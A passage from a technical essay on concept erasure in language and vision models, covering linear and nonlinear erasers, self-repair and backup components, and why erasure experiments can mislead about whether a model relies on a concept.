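| LEACE and LEOPARD | 250 | 59.7 | 70.1 |
| LEACE and LEOPARD | 50 | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| Random guessing | – | 53.5 | 33.5 |

Bringing the gender probe close to chance required deleting more than 700 directions, which lowered accuracy on occupation by 26 points. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because gender and occupation are correlated in the biographies. But in an erasure experiment, an edit this large would raise the same doubts as INLP did on BERT.

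More flexible edits can do less harm to other information. Saillenfest and Lemberger also tested KRaM, which trains a neural network to transform the activations so that examples with the same concept value spread apart. In the tweets, where race and sentiment were uncorrelated by design, KRaM reduced the race probe's accuracy to 53.7%, while a sentiment classifier's accuracy fell only from 75.8% to 73.9%. LEOPARD did worse on both, with 57.2% for race and 70.2% for sentiment. In the biographies, however, KRaM reduced accuracy on occupation to 51.4%.

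The most thorough results come from Avitan and colleagues' MANCE++. It applies LEACE, removes the main difference in covariance, then repeatedly trains a nonlinear probe and moves each activation in the direction that weakens the probe's prediction. As in MANCE, these moves are limited to directions in which activations naturally vary. In 37 of the 39 combinations of model and concept, MANCE++ lowered accuracy on a chosen control concept by no more than 3 points. Across those 37, new nonlinear probes predicted the erased concept no better than guessing on average. A version without the limit on direction met the same 3-point limit in only 30 combinations, and left probes with an advantage of almost 10 points over guessing.

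These probes were small networks that shared one design and were trained briefly, so a stronger probe might still find the concept. Each combination also had only one control concept, such as a person's profession when the target was gender. The experiment didn't measure what else the edits removed, or whether the language models still worked with the edited activations.

d_model, a company that develops training tasks for AI agents, asked agents to invent erasure algorithms that outperform existing methods under the same experimental constraints. It reports that the agents' erasers beat LEACE against nonlinear probes while keeping the edits just as targeted. If so, at least some of the information LEACE leaves behind could be removed without extra damage. This is consistent with the proof that LEACE makes the smallest possible edit, because that proof covers only edits that achieve linear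 guardedness.

### What perfect erasure must cost

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) defines perfect erasure as making the mutual information with the concept exactly zero, and asks how much other information can survive. Let h′ be the edited activation, computed from h without access to the concept's label. Then:

I(h′; h) = I(h′; h, Z)

= I(h′; Z) + I(h′; h | Z)

= I(h′; h | Z) ≤ H(h | Z)

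The first line holds because h′ depends on Z only through h. The second line splits the information into two parts, and perfect erasure makes the first part zero. A perfect eraser can keep at most H(h | Z), the uncertainty about the original activation that remains once the concept is known.

In the product example, the activation contains 2 bits and the limit is 1 bit, which an eraser reaches by keeping a and deleting b. In general, an eraser that reaches the limit loses only as much information as the activation had about the concept, which is at most 1 bit for a concept with two values.

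The paper also describes erasers that reach the limit, called perfect erasure functions. They require a finite set of possible activations, each belonging to only one concept value. The groups of activations for each value must also be the same size and have matching probabilities. The eraser pairs activations from different groups and sends both to the same point, so an observer who sees that point cannot tell which group it came from.

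When the groups don't match, perfect erasure is still possible but preserves less information. Finding the best pairing is then computationally hard, so the paper uses an approximation. With real data, the method must also estimate the distributions from a limited sample. On word vectors and text representations from GPT-4, the method still removed more of the concept than LEACE and several nonlinear erasers.

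However, the limit depends only on the number of bits preserved, not on how the model uses them. Suppose an eraser for gender works on a small vocabulary of equally common words. Pairing "king" with "queen" and "waiter" with "waitress" preserves as many bits as pairing "king" with "waitress" and "waiter" with "queen". But a frozen layer that detects royalty would keep working after the first edit and fail after the second. An eraser can therefore be perfect by this measure and still be useless for finding out what a model relies on.

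An edit can sometimes stop every nonlinear reader from recovering a concept without destroying other information. If an activation stores an unrelated feature a in one entry and Z in another, deleting the second entry removes Z completely and leaves a intact. But no such edit exists when other features jointly determine the concept. In the product example, neither a nor b alone predicts Z, so a researcher checking for features correlated with Z would find none, yet any edit that keeps both a and b also keeps Z.

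Even a linear eraser can damage one feature when it removes another that shares its direction. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) studied small networks that compress 16 features into four numbers, with features A and B at opposite ends of one axis. Erasing B with LEACE reduced detection of B to chance, but also raised the error in reconstructing A from 0.020 to 0.044.

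Experiments are needed to determine which case a real concept resembles. The results for MANCE++ suggest that the conjecture is too pessimistic about moderately strong probes and one named control concept, but they do not refute it for stronger readers or unlabelled information. Gender in a biography may well be closer to the product example, since a combination of college, job and hobbies can reveal it when no single detail does.

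### What the frozen layers can read

The main reply to these findings is that a probe is trained on the edited activations, whereas the model's later layers keep the weights they learned on unedited ones. If those layers can't read what remains of the concept, the model can't use it, even if a probe can recover it.

Fel and colleagues found that, in their small network, a nonlinear probe could already read the product code just after the first erasure, before any refitting. With further training, the code grew stronger and the next block learned to decode it. When they removed that block and left only a linear output with a single score, a nonlinear probe still explained 93% of the feature's variance, but the network's accuracy fell to 50%. DINOv2 was also training throughout its recovery, so that result does not show that a frozen model would recover the background in the same way.

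If the concept became linearly readable again in a later layer, that would not show that the model uses it either. Even a ReLU layer with random weights tends to make products such as ab easier to read linearly, because some of its units respond to combinations of a and b. The layers after that may not use the result.

But frozen layers sometimes seem to use information that linear probes miss. When Rozanova and colleagues used INLP to erase the correct answer from RoBERTa's activations, the model's accuracy barely fell. Its nonlinear classifier may have used information about the answer that linear probes could not detect.

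Any nonlinear information about the concept that remains after a linear erasure matters most when the model's output doesn't change. The model may have used that information, so the unchanged output doesn't show that it can do without the concept.

A researcher can test a particular model by keeping its later layers frozen and comparing three runs:

1. Erase the concept with LEACE.
2. Apply LEACE, then a further edit that also defeats nonlinear probes.
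3. Apply LEACE, then a control edit as large as the one in the second run, but which leaves the concept readable by nonlinear probes.

If the second run differs from the first by no more than the third does, the frozen layers were probably not using the remainder. A larger difference suggests that they were. One reader of d_model's post described a similar test on ESM-2, a model of protein sequences. After a linear erasure of information about the protein's local shape, an edit that also targeted second-order information reduced the probability of the correct amino acid by 2%. We would expect a drop if the model used the remainder, but one this small could also come from damage to other information.

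The comparison can mislead when other features jointly determine the concept. In the product example, stopping nonlinear probes from recovering the concept may require deleting b. That would harm a model that uses b directly, even if it never computes ab.

A second check avoids this by comparing the model's average output scores for each value of the concept after LEACE alone. Every linear function of the activation now has the same average for each value, so any difference between the average scores must come from nonlinear use of the remainder. The average score is 0 for both values of Z if the model outputs b, but 2 for one value and 0 for the other if it outputs |a + b|. The check requires raw scores, because converting them to probabilities is itself nonlinear. It also works only if the edited activation is the model's sole source of information about the concept, which is rarely true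 when neighbouring words reveal it too.

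## Why a model can rely on a concept and survive its erasure

Even if an edit removes every trace of a concept from an activation and the model's behavior doesn't change, the model may still have relied on the concept. The negative inference also requires that no other route supplies the concept (premise 5), and networks often have other routes.

### Overdetermination and preemption

Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks hit it at the same moment and either alone would have broken it, philosophers call the breaking overdetermined. If Suzy's rock breaks the bottle first and Billy's flies through the space where it stood, Suzy's throw preempts Billy's. In both cases the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so comparing what happens with and without it wrongly suggests that her throw contributed nothing.

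A network can contain both overdetermination and preemption. Let a₁ and a₂ be two copies of a concept, each 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent or deleted. If the output is a₁ + a₂, capped at 1, the two copies overdetermine it. If the output is a₁ + (1 − a₁)a₂, the first copy preempts the second, because the second has no effect while the first is active. In both cases, when the concept is present, deleting one copy leaves the output at 1 and deleting both reduces it to 0. The two formulas agree for every combination of values, so we cannot distinguish them by deleting copies and recording only the output.

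Mueller expects this to be a frequent problem, because redundancy is much more common in neural networks than in everyday life. On this account, preemption should be easier to uncover, because a researcher can delete the cause already found and look for another. But that works only if the backup is incomplete. In the formula above, deleting the first copy changes nothing, so the researcher would not have identified it as a cause.

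Mueller also cautions against overstating the problem. Several causes in a network usually add up, so each makes a measurable difference, and as of 2024 no one had confirmed a case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested how far effects add up on two-step questions, such as one that goes from *The Lion King* to Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons, overwrote each of their 4,096 subsets with values from the first-step question, and measured the effect.

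Among questions where the full group of neurons changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it too, for example from "Scar" to "Simba", in 3 of 10 questions in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in a third. A group of neurons that changes an answer may therefore not be the only one that can. The original answer was not overdetermined, though, because if either subset had been enough to sustain "Scar", changing the other would not have replaced it. A subset's effect was typically about 80% of the sum of its neurons' separate effects, which suggests some overlap but not full redundancy.

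### Where a second copy has to be

If the edited activation contains two linear copies of a concept, LEACE removes both, because its guarantee covers every entry and every weighted sum of entries. For example, if the activation is (Z + n₁, Z + n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are independent noise of equal size, LEACE turns it into ((n₁ − n₂)/2, (n₂ − n₁)/2), which contains neither copy. INLP would also remove both. A linear copy survives if the researcher deletes only one probe's direction, as in Jiang's experiments.

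In *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022), Tucker, Eisape and colleagues studied the same weakness in a different kind of edit. They adjusted BERT's activations until a probe predicted a different grammatical structure for the sentence. If the probe uses one copy of the structure and the model uses another, this edit changes only the probe's copy, and the model's answer stays the same.

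Tucker and colleagues looked for such copies by splitting BERT's 768 entries into halves and estimating how much information each half gave about a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. The first half gave 2.2 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the second 2.6, and the whole activation only 2.7, so the halves mostly repeat each other. To address this, they trained a "dropout probe" while hiding random entries, so that it had to learn to use all the copies.

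An earlier study found no evidence that a BERT model trained to answer questions used syntax. But edits made with dropout probes clearly changed its answers to questions such as "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?" Supplying the correct syntactic structure also improved its answers to a harder set of questions.

Two versions of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another showed no effect with any probe. Tucker and colleagues suggest that these models may not use syntax, but the tests could easily have missed it if they do. Both models gave the same answer to every ambiguous prompt even before the edit. One of them already scored 99% on a second test, so the correct structure could hardly have improved its score.

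Dropout probes correct a fault in the probe, and they cannot reach copies outside the activation. These are the copies that matter for LEACE:

- Other positions. Attention, the step in which a transformer moves information between positions, can rebuild a word's part of speech from its neighbours.
- Unedited components. An edit to the output of one attention head, one of several units that do this in parallel, leaves whatever the other heads have written.
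- Later layers. These can compute the concept again from any source the edit has not reached.

Earlier layers are less of a problem, because an edit to the whole activation also covers what they have added to it.

### Self-repair

Researchers first noticed how well networks compensate for deletions in experiments that removed components rather than concepts. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family as it completed factual statements. They replaced one attention layer's output at a time with that layer's output on unrelated prompts, and measured how much each later layer contributed to the score of the word the model had originally predicted.

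A later attention layer often contributed more than before. Some later MLP layers, which process each position separately, normally lower the predicted word's score, and they now lowered it less. Together, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score at middle layers. DeepMind had trained this model without dropout, a suspected cause of this recovery that randomly disables parts of a network during training.

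A single deletion can understate how much a model relies on what was deleted. When GPT-2 small, an older language model, completes a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, three attention heads normally help to supply "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three lowers the score margin between the right and wrong names by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads compensate. Removing those eight as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

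Gong and colleagues also prove that a completely dormant backup can look exactly like a component that never matters. The two can have the same activation, the same effect on the output when slightly changed, and no effect when removed alone. Only removing the main component distinguishes them.

A model can also compensate without a backup. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) deleted individual heads in several models on ordinary text. Before producing its output, a transformer divides the activation by a measure of the activation's size. Deleting a head usually makes the activation smaller, so this division enlarges everything that remains, including the score of the correct word. By a rough estimate, this enlargement made up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average. An eraser that deletes hundreds of directions, as INLP can, should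 have a similar effect.

Compensation was also generally partial, though it sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution. It varied greatly from word to word, even for the same head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

### Compensation as a fixed opposing influence

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue for a single explanation in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They claim that the components that seem to compensate for a deletion were already opposing the deleted signal, and that the deletion merely releases that opposition.

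They tested this on language models that judge whether a statement is true. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted, and described every edit to a neuron as a dose, λ:

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here v is the value the researcher gives the neuron, m is the midpoint of its two ordinary values for the pair, and Δ is its value on the partner statement minus its value on the current one. A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between its values on the true and false statements, and −1 gives it the partner's value.

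For example, suppose a neuron's activation is 5 for the true statement and 1 for the false one. Then m = 3, and Δ = −4 when the model reads the true statement. Setting the neuron to zero, a common way to delete it, gives λ = 2 × 3 / (−4) = −1.5. This replaces the signal for "true" with an exaggerated signal for "false". When the model reads the false statement, the same deletion gives λ = +1.5 and strengthens the existing signal for "false".

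In each of four models, Ahmad and colleagues found one or two neurons that carried just over half of the model's total effect on the true-or-false verdict. They set these core neurons to various doses and measured how much other directions in later layers contributed to the correct verdict. Between −1 and +1, the contribution E approximately followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The term "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the core neurons. If γ is negative, the direction opposes the core signal and is called a counterweight. If γ is positive, it passes the signal on and is called a relay.

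Suppose that at dose λ, the core neurons add 3λ to the margin for the correct answer and a counterweight subtracts λ. The ordinary margin, at λ = 1, is 3 − 1 = 2. At λ = 0, both terms vanish and the margin falls by 2. The counterweight's response to the core signal never changed, though a researcher who expected a fall of 3 might think it had begun to compensate for the loss.

The core neurons could affect 81 later directions. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted at doses of −1, 0 and +1 predicted the contributions at −½ and +½ with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. This is evidence against a backup that switches on at some threshold, though other smooth curves could fit equally well. In GPT-2's name task, the intervention could reach ten heads. Seven of them followed the law, and all seven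 were counterweights.

The counterweight example also produces the pattern that Gong and colleagues found in GPT-2. Removing the core signal lowers performance by 2, removing only the counterweight raises it by 1, and removing both lowers it by 2, which is twice the sum of the separate effects. Their ratio of 1.9 therefore doesn't by itself show that the other heads were dormant.

Ahmad and colleagues tested mainly one task, with a single-word answer, and chose directions whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. The proportion of counterweights could be quite different for other tasks or directions. The law also fails beyond a dose of −1, where the response levels off. Three of the ten GPT-2 heads didn't follow the law, so the results don't rule out true backups.

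A backup can make the negative inference fail, because it supplies the missing information and can hide a cause completely. Premise 5 may still hold when there is a counterweight, which supplies no information. In the example, the margin changes by 2 for each unit of dose, and deletion measures this correctly. It understates only the core neurons' own contribution, which is 3. If a counterweight cancelled a signal entirely, the output would not vary with that signal, and a researcher would be right to infer that the model did not rely on it there.

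### The size of a galaxy

Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, provide an unusually complete example because they changed a concept in the input, deleted the component that best encoded it, and erased it with LEACE. The model, AION-1, processes galaxy data through 12 layers, called blocks. They kept its weights fixed and trained a small network, the readout, to predict redshift from its output. Redshift is the stretching of a galaxy's light as the universe expands, which indicates the galaxy's distance.

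The model's accuracy, measured by R² (the share of the variation in redshift that the predictions explain), was 0.869 when it received only each galaxy's brightness in several colours, and 0.931 when it also received an image. The concept was spatial extent, meaning how widely a galaxy's light is spread across the sky.

When the researchers replaced every image with a compact blob of the same brightness, R² fell from 0.931 to 0.556. Blurring the images to make the galaxies look larger lowered it to 0.766. The blob worsened predictions most for the most extended galaxies, and the blur worsened them most for the least extended, as one would expect if the model relied on extent. But extent may not explain the whole pattern, because a blob also removes other details, which are easier to see in large galaxies, and a blur removes the most detail from small ones.

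Next, they looked for extent inside the first block, where most of the benefit of the images arises. A linear probe predicted extent best from the output of attention head 1, with an R² of 0.767, compared with 0.643 for the next best head. Yet setting head 1's output to zero changed the accuracy of the redshift predictions by less than 0.002, even among the most extended galaxies. Replacing a galaxy's head 1 output with that of another galaxy with a similar redshift but a very different extent also had almost no effect, so the null result was not specific to zeroing the output.

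The test could detect an important head, since zeroing head 3, from which extent was hardest to read, lowered R² by 0.052. Zeroing head 1 made little difference because the other heads contained much of the same information. A probe given the other eleven heads could read extent with an R² of 0.771, about as well as a probe given head 1 alone.

Finally, the researchers used LEACE to erase extent from the first block's whole output. The table shows how well newly trained linear probes could read extent and redshift at later points. The control is a LEACE eraser fitted to shuffled extent labels.

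| Point in the model | Extent, unedited | Extent, erased | Redshift, unedited | Redshift, erased | Redshift, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of block 1 (edited) | 0.903 | 0.000 | 0.820 | 0.715 | 0.819 |
| After attention in block 2 | 0.912 | 0.909 | 0.823 | 0.817 | 0.823 |
| Output of block 2 | 0.915 | 0.910 | 0.836 | 0.817 | 0.830 |
| End of the encoder | 0.936 | 0.913 | 0.918 | 0.865 | 0.908 |

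Extent was almost fully readable again after a single attention step. The way the researchers fitted the eraser helps explain this. The model represents each galaxy as 585 tokens. They fitted LEACE to the average of those tokens but applied it to each one, so its guarantee covers the average and not the individual tokens. Suppose one token holds z and another holds −z. Their average is always zero, so the eraser removes nothing, but an attention head that gives more weight to the first token can recover z. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the model rebuilt the erased representation or formed a different one.

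Redshift followed a different pattern. The erasure lowered its R² by 0.105 at the edited point, but by only 0.006 after the next attention step. The loss then grew to about 0.054 by the end, compared with about 0.011 for the control. So most of the final loss arose in later layers, which added less information about redshift than they normally do, even though a probe could read extent almost as well as before.

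One explanation is that later layers needed extent in its original form. Another is that they processed the edited activations poorly, which the control would only partly reveal. The redshift figures in the table also come from new probes rather than the readout, so they measure how much linearly readable information was lost, not how much the model's predictions changed.

A researcher who had only zeroed head 1 would have concluded that AION-1 does not use extent. The input test and the LEACE test both suggest that it does, although neither is conclusive alone.

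### Recovery across BERT's layers

The original amnesic probing study found similar recovery in BERT. The researchers erased coarse part of speech at one layer, then trained new probes on every later layer. In the copying task, where BERT could see the word it had to predict, erasing from any of the first seven layers lowered the later probes' accuracy by only 6 to 13 percentage points. Erasing from a layer after the seventh lowered it by 17 to 46 points.

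When the researchers hid the word, recovery was worse after early erasures. After they erased part of speech from the second layer, later probes were only 33% to 42% accurate, compared with 32% for always guessing the most common value. This is probably because the edited activation in the copying task still identified the word, and later layers could work out its part of speech from that. If so, part of the recovery came from nonlinear information left at the edited position rather than from another route.

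When layers are compared, one may seem unimportant because later layers can replace what the edit removed, even if the model normally uses the concept there. In the copying task, erasure harmed word prediction most at layer 11, which has only one layer after it. With hidden words, it did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12. In most of these cases, later layers recovered little of what was erased, or there were no later layers to recover it.

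### Ways to rule out another route

The most direct remedy is to erase the concept everywhere. Concept scrubbing erases it at every layer but leaves the clues in neighbouring words, so a researcher could also erase each neighbour's part of speech from the activation. With 18 parts of speech and two neighbours on each side, this would remove up to 5 × 17 = 85 directions at every layer instead of 17.

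That would still leave the word "to", which itself suggests that a verb follows. Erasing this clue would remove much of what identifies the word, and the model might then fail for reasons unrelated to part of speech. Scrubbing already made some Pythia models predict worse than a table of token frequencies. Erasing more widely therefore makes an unchanged output stronger evidence that the model didn't rely on the concept, but it also makes a changed output harder to interpret.

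A narrower approach is to erase the concept at several chosen places at once. Testing every combination is practical for Yavuz's 12 neurons, but not for GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, which can form more than 10²³ groups of 20. Gong and colleagues instead remove a known set of heads, then measure how much the effect of removing each remaining head has grown. In GPT-2's name task, their score ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they first removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the result depended on removing the right heads.

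The same procedure should work for concepts. For example, a researcher could erase part-of-speech information at one place in the model, then look for places where a second erasure has a larger effect than it would have alone. But the procedure requires a good first guess about where the model uses the concept, and Gong and colleagues tested it only on heads.

Restoring information can reveal substitutes that deletion misses. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes connections in a network as AND gates, which need all their inputs, OR gates, which need only one, and ADDER gates, which sum them. It proves that deletion tests cannot find every input to an OR gate, whereas restoration tests can. However, restoration tests miss inputs to AND gates. To test a concept this way, a researcher would erase it everywhere and then restore it in one place at a time. If restoring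 it in either of two places brings the behaviour back, each place is enough without the other.

The easiest check is to train new probes at every layer after the erasure, as Zhang and colleagues did. If the concept becomes readable again, an unchanged output is not evidence that the model can do without it, and the researcher can erase it again at the layer where it returned. If the concept stays unreadable, an unchanged output is stronger evidence that the model can do without it, although a linear probe would miss any nonlinear form of the concept.

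## Why a model can ignore a concept and still be disrupted by its erasure

Erasing a concept can change a model's output even if the output never depended on it. The positive inference rules this out by assuming that later layers process edited activations as they process ordinary ones (premise 3). A very small network shows how this assumption can fail. The first entry of its activation, h₁, carries the concept and is always +1 or −1, equally often. The second entry, h₂, is independent of the concept. The output is:

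output = h₂ + 10 × ReLU(0.5 − |h₁|)

On ordinary inputs, |h₁| is 1, so the ReLU unit receives −0.5 and returns 0. The output is then h₂ whether h₁ is +1 or −1, so the network doesn't rely on the concept. But INLP and LEACE both set h₁ to 0. The ReLU unit then returns 0.5, and the output rises by 5 on every input.

The erasure is complete and leaves h₂ intact, so the first two premises hold. The output changes because the network has never received an activation with h₁ = 0, and training doesn't penalise strange responses to activations that never occur.

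### How edits leave the natural range

Grant and colleagues prove that one common edit, which replaces some entries of an activation with those of another, usually produces activations outside the natural range. Suppose the natural activations for a class fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin, and two of them are (r, 0) and (0, r). Replacing the second entry of the first activation with that of the second gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.41r from the centre. Among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes avoid this.

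The proof's conclusions about swaps don't carry over to deletion. In the small network, every value of h₁ occurs with every value of h₂, so a swap always produces an ordinary activation, while deletion never does.

Three kinds of edit have been found to push a language model's activations outside their natural range, and they differ in how closely they resemble erasure. Mean-difference patching adds the difference between two groups' averages to an activation. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into a small number of features and rebuilds it from them. Boundless distributed alignment search (DAS) swaps values along learned directions.

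Mean-difference patching is the most similar to erasure, because LEACE also moves activations along the difference in averages. But patching moves one group to where the other is, while LEACE moves both to a common average. The autoencoder isn't meant to remove anything, and DAS replaces a concept's value instead of deleting it. So although the measurements are evidence that edits often move activations outside their natural range, we can't tell from them how far outside it erasure moves activations.

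### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call this departure from natural activations divergence, and consider it harmless to many claims about a network if it has no effect on the computation in question. Let v be the departure and ψ the part of the network that the claim concerns. Then v has no effect if, for every natural activation x under consideration:

ψ(x + v) = ψ(x)

For example, v may lie in a direction that the next layer's weights map to zero. A divergence that leaves the final output unchanged may still change the activations in the layers in between, so whether it is harmless depends on the claim being made.

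Divergence is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural activations but affects behaviour after the edit. In one of their examples, three ReLU units feed a score, and a positive score means class A. The third unit receives x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄ and outputs zero on every natural activation. Adding the mean difference (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5) to the class B activation (0, 0, 1, 0) makes the network output A, as expected. But only the third unit is active after the edit, so the expected output comes from a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

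A smaller edit avoids the problem here. If we add t times the mean difference, the third unit receives 1.5t − 1, so it turns on only when t exceeds two thirds. LEACE moves each activation in this example by half the mean difference, so the third unit stays off.

An edit can also cause dormant changes, which affect the model's behavior in some contexts but not in the ones tested. Suppose the network with the output h₂ + 10 × ReLU(0.5 − |h₁|) answers "yes" when its output exceeds 10, and h₂ is below 5 in every test. Erasure adds 5 to the output without changing any answer. On a new input with h₂ = 7, erasure changes the answer from "no" to "yes".

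To keep edited activations closer to natural ones, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS training. It penalises the distance between an edited activation and the average of natural activations that already have the values the edit should produce. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, giving this penalty a small weight reduced divergence without making the swaps less accurate. In tests on artificial data, alignments with more divergence also transferred less well to new classes. Grant and colleagues caution that hidden pathways may remain even when divergence is reduced.

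This method doesn't extend easily to erasure, because it needs natural examples of the intended result. A researcher who wants to change a noun's representation into a verb's can average the activations of real verbs. But every word in a sentence has a part of speech, so a researcher who wants to erase part of speech has no natural activations to average.

### Choosing a replacement value

Researchers who delete a whole component, such as an attention head, must replace its output with something. Zero is the simplest choice, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that we have no reason to expect zero to be neutral. Zeroing can even reverse a neuron's signal, as the dose law showed. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) notes that zeroing an irrelevant component can also push later, relevant components outside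 their normal range, because they all read from the same running total.

Other options are the component's average value, its value on a random input (resampling), or the constant that does the least damage. The table shows the mean squared change in the output when each option is applied to h₁ in two networks. The first is the network above, which ignores the concept. The second outputs h₂ + h₁, so it relies on the concept.

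| Replacement for h₁ | Network that ignores the concept | Network that relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 25 | 1 |
| Average | 25 | 1 |
| Value from a random input | 0 | 2 |
| Least damaging constant | 0 | 1 |

Replacing h₁ with zero or its average makes the network that ignores the concept seem much more dependent on it than the network that uses it. The result for the average also depends on how common each value of h₁ is. If h₁ were +1 on 90% of inputs, its average would be 0.8, and substituting that would not disturb the first network at all.

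Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which a replacement can do damage. Deletion removes information that the model needs. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which may make the model treat the input as a different one or produce activations it never met in training. To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, they use the constant a* that keeps the model's predictions closest to the original ones:

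a* = the value of a that minimises E[ L(M(X, a), M(X)) ]

Here M(X) is the model's normal prediction for input X, M(X, a) is its prediction when the component is set to a, and L measures the difference between the two predictions.

No replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage on average than the constant a*. The expected loss for any such method is a weighted average of the expected losses from the individual values it might insert, and none of those is lower than the expected loss from a*. Since a* also contains no information about the input, any extra damage from another such method comes from spoofing.

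For the median component in GPT-2's name task, the loss from the best constant was 11.1% of the loss from zero, 17.7% of the loss from resampling and 33.0% of the loss from the average. Most of the damage measured by the usual methods was therefore spoofing. Resampling does well in the first network in the table, but in a real model it can insert a specific wrong signal, such as one for another name.

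These results are for attention heads and MLP layers, but Li and Janson define a component broadly enough to include a single direction. Their argument therefore also applies to a concept stored along one direction.

### Why a small edit can still disrupt

LEACE reduces the risk of disruption because it minimizes the mean squared change to the activations, but the smallest edit isn't always the least disruptive. In the network that ignores the concept, LEACE sets h₁ to 0, which disrupts the output. This changes h₁ by 1 on every input, so the mean squared change is 1. Setting h₁ to +1 on every input would also erase the concept completely and would leave the output the same, but it would change h₁ by 2 on half the inputs and not at all on the rest, for a mean squared change of 2.

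The same can happen when a concept's values form separate clusters. A point midway between two clusters may not resemble any activation in either, even though it is fairly close to both. If the clusters overlap, the midpoint is more likely to be an ordinary activation.

### The dispute over illusory subspaces

An edit can also activate a dormant pathway because of how researchers choose the edit's direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a network that turns a number x into the activation (x, 0, x), then outputs twice the second entry plus the third. The output is always x. The first entry is disconnected, because the output does not depend on it. The second is dormant, because it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed. Only the third carries x to the output.

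The direction (1, 1, 0) combines the disconnected and dormant entries. If we run the network on an input of 1 but replace the activation's component along this direction with the one from an input of 5, the activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The direction seems to carry x to the output, although neither of its entries normally does.

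Deletion is misleading in the same way. Removing the component along (1, 1, 0) turns (1, 0, 1) into (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output is 2 × (−0.5) + 1 = 0. The output is 0 for every x, so a researcher would conclude that the network needs this direction.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to train a direction in an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the name task, with the aim of swapping information about which name came first. They tested it on new sentences:

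- Swapping along the learned direction removed 46.7% of the score margin between the right and wrong names.
- Swapping only the part of the direction that can affect the layer's output removed 13.5%.
- Swapping the layer's whole activation increased the margin by 8%.

They also found an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so finding one is weak evidence that the layer has learned to use name order.

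In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the term "illusion". They show that the direction (0, 0, 1), which plainly carries x in the small network, also fails the test of removing the disconnected part. Part of this direction, (0, −0.4, 0.8), has no effect on the output, because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Swapping along only the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. They also note that the learned direction in GPT-2 changed only 4.2% of answers, and they interpret this as a failure to find the concept.

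The first objection is a good reason not to rely on that test alone. Makelov and colleagues accept that the choice of axes affects which directions in the small network count as disconnected or dormant. They also accept that the MLP layer might contain two signals about name order that normally cancel, though they consider this unlikely.

However, both views lead to the same conclusion about reliance, as they do when a counterweight cancels a signal completely. Swapping the layer's whole activation did not move the answer towards the other name, so the model does not seem to rely on that layer's representation of name order.

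*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) uses the effect of swapping the whole activation as a general baseline. It proves that when an activation is divided into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping each part add up to approximately the effect of swapping the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if swapping the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

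They found that training often selects such parts. On a sentiment task, they used DAS to find directions in the last activation before the output of six small models, with a training objective that kept rewarding larger effects. Swapping along these directions moved the answer 2.0 to 4.8 times as far as replacing the entire input did. When they trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input, across a wider set of 14 models, the swap moved the answer about as far as replacing the input did.

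INLP and LEACE are less vulnerable to this problem because they choose directions from activations and labels, without regard to the effect on the output. LEACE also moves activations only along differences between group averages, so it doesn't change a dormant entry that never varies. But the problem can return if a researcher tries many layers or erasers and reports only the largest effect. LEACE also still disrupts the network that ignores h₁, because that network's dormant response lies along the concept's own direction, between the concept's two natural values.

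### What the controls can detect

As in the chest-tube example, neither of amnesic probing's controls would expose the mistake about the network that ignores the concept. In an activation with hundreds of entries, a random edit of the same size would barely change h₁. Restoring the label and retraining the later layers would recover the original output, but the retrained layers could do this by subtracting 5, without using the label.

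Another check is to measure how far the edited activations are from natural ones. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes software for studying reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The software uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation is from the average relative to how much activations vary in each direction. When an activation is distant, the software classifies the divergence as harmless if it has a small effect on the score and pernicious if the effect is large.

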